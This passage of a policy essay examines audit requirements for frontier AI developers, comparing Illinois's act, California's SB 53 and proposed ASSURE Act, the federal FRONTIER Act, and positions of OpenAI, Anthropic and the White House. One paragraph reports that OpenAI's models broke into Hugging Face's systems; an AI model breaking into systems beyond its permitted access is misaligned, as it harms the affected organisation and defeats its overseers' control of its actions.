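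All of these failures could occur under frontier AI laws. For example, the public would learn nothing about discrimination or job losses from even a perfect audit under the Illinois act.

Voluntary audits can also give people false reassurance. A signatory of the accord could announce that it has an independent auditor and never publish the auditor's findings. A legally required audit probably reassures people more, because they assume that the state has set a proper standard. This is a good reason to make auditors publish their findings and state what they did not examine.

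It would be a reason to leave audits voluntary only if a legislature could not pass those terms. That could happen, since lawmakers dropped audit clauses from two bills in 2025, and supporters may be tempted to accept a weak clause to get one enacted.

### Start dates as a compromise

Lawmakers have mostly responded to the shortage of auditors by delaying the start of required audits, but they disagree about how much time the market needs. California's SB 1047 would have started audits about 16 months after the legislature passed it. The July 2025 proposal for SB 53 allowed about four and a half years, until 2030. Illinois's 2028 date gives a delay close to SB 1047's.

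A delay helps only if people use it to prepare. An audit firm has little reason to train a team in 2025 for work that begins in 2030, especially if it suspects the legislature will postpone the date again. Much of the preparation might therefore happen in the last year or two before the requirement begins, however far off that is.

Delaying audits also leaves a period when nobody outside the companies has to check compliance. California began requiring frameworks in January 2026, so starting audits in 2030 would have left a gap of four years. In the first of those years, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. An auditor could have examined OpenAI's controls beforehand, though that might not have prevented the break-in. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the incident.

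The FRONTIER Act delays adequacy assessments until the government has licensed an independent verification organization (IVO). That is sensible, but if the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security never licensed one, the assessments would never begin, and if only one qualified, all the largest developers would have to use it. Congress could add a deadline after which federal staff would do the assessments.

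A legislature could also start with the easier work, requiring compliance audits in the first year and adequacy assessments two years later. Developer A's test records are ready for an auditor now, but judging whether its 60 percent threshold is adequate takes expertise that is still scarce.

### What companies and advocates want

At least one AI company supports mandatory audits. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told lawmakers that the company supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, including independent audits for the largest developers. OpenAI had already backed state AI legislation, but this was the first time it had supported a federal requirement that third parties assess developers' work, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

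Support for parts of a bill is weaker evidence than support for all of it. The FRONTIER Act would also displace state audit rules, and any developer operating nationwide might accept one federal audit to avoid several different state ones. Two weeks after Lehane's statement, OpenAI signed the White House accord, so it evidently doesn't see voluntary and mandatory audits as alternatives.

Anthropic supported state laws that require companies to publish their safety practices, but by June 2026 it had concluded that AI was advancing too fast for transparency to be enough. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* cites Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities.

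Anthropic's proposal would require developers to hire at least one qualified independent evaluator, who would publish a review of the company's own tests and risk reports. This review would be closer to an adequacy assessment than the Illinois audit is, because the evaluator could criticize a weak test even if the company had carried it out as promised. The rules would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws, if the developer earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. Governments and industry would set standards for evaluators and ensure that evaluators had funding and access to models. The government could also block dangerous releases. Anthropic accepts that policymakers might begin with a lighter approach and tighten it as the field of evaluators matures.

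Under a law requiring audits, the company would still hire its own evaluator, so the problem of selection would remain. But the law would also bind Anthropic's competitors, unlike Anthropic's voluntary commitment to pause.

The Trump administration prefers to rely on the companies. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them. Trump's reasons are economic growth and competition with China. He has promised never to "stifle the growth" of the technology and says the United States is ahead. Both are arguments against rules that slow development, so they apply more to requiring approval in advance than to a yearly check of records.

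Technology companies have also opposed stricter rules at the state level, and *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that their lobbying weakened SB 53 before it passed. Illinois leaves most audit methods to the auditor. The complaint that audits would lock in a young field's practices too early has some force, but mainly against laws that prescribe those methods.

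Critics of self-policing doubt that companies' interests match the public's. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that only strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm. On this view, an audit mandate helps but isn't enough, because a company can pass its audit and still be under pressure to release too soon.

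In comments that the NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, collected for a 2024 report, the union federation AFL-CIO called for mandatory audits. The accounting firm PwC suggested a middle course, in which a company would have to disclose either an outside check or the lack of one. Under that rule, Developer B could stay unaudited but would have to say so. The rule would need no new auditors and would remove the uncertainty found in New York City, where researchers could not tell what a company's silence meant. But B might be willing to make that embarrassing disclosure every year, and PwC, which sells audits, would benefit if other companies chose to be audited instead.

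### California's proposed ASSURE Act

California may soon consider a much stronger mandate. AB 1, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced on December 7, 2026, would build on SB 53 by placing state-assigned evaluators inside large frontier developers, according to her office's *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026).

Her office argues that voluntary disclosure has already proved inadequate. It is unclear whether any incident of the past year, including the attack on Hugging Face, was serious enough for SB 53 to require a report, so the public learned about the recent incidents largely because companies chose to reveal them. The companies deserve some credit for their openness, but a less candid developer might have said nothing.

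The bill would require developers to assess catastrophic risk before using a model internally and before releasing it. They would have 24 hours to report a critical safety incident to the government, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The state's Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders, including orders to suspend a model's training, use or release.

AB 1 sets its threshold for a large developer at $100 million a year in spending on frontier AI research and development. A start-up with no revenue that spent $150 million would need an embedded evaluator in California but would not need an auditor in Illinois.

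If the state assigned evaluators, developers could not choose lenient ones. But the shortage of experts would matter more, because the state would have to find evaluators with the right skills for every large developer.

A companion bill, SB 27, would require developers to report every month how they divide their computing power between reducing risk, research and development, and serving customers, and someone independent would have to verify the figures. Computing use is easier to check than the adequacy of a safeguard because computer records can show how much power a project used. Classifying the projects would be harder. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests could count as reducing risk or as product development, and a company that wanted to look careful would report it as reducing risk.

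California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sponsors both bills with the advocacy groups Encode AI and Secure AI Project. Newsweek notes that the draft Great American AI Act could conflict with some of California's proposed requirements if Congress adopted it as written.
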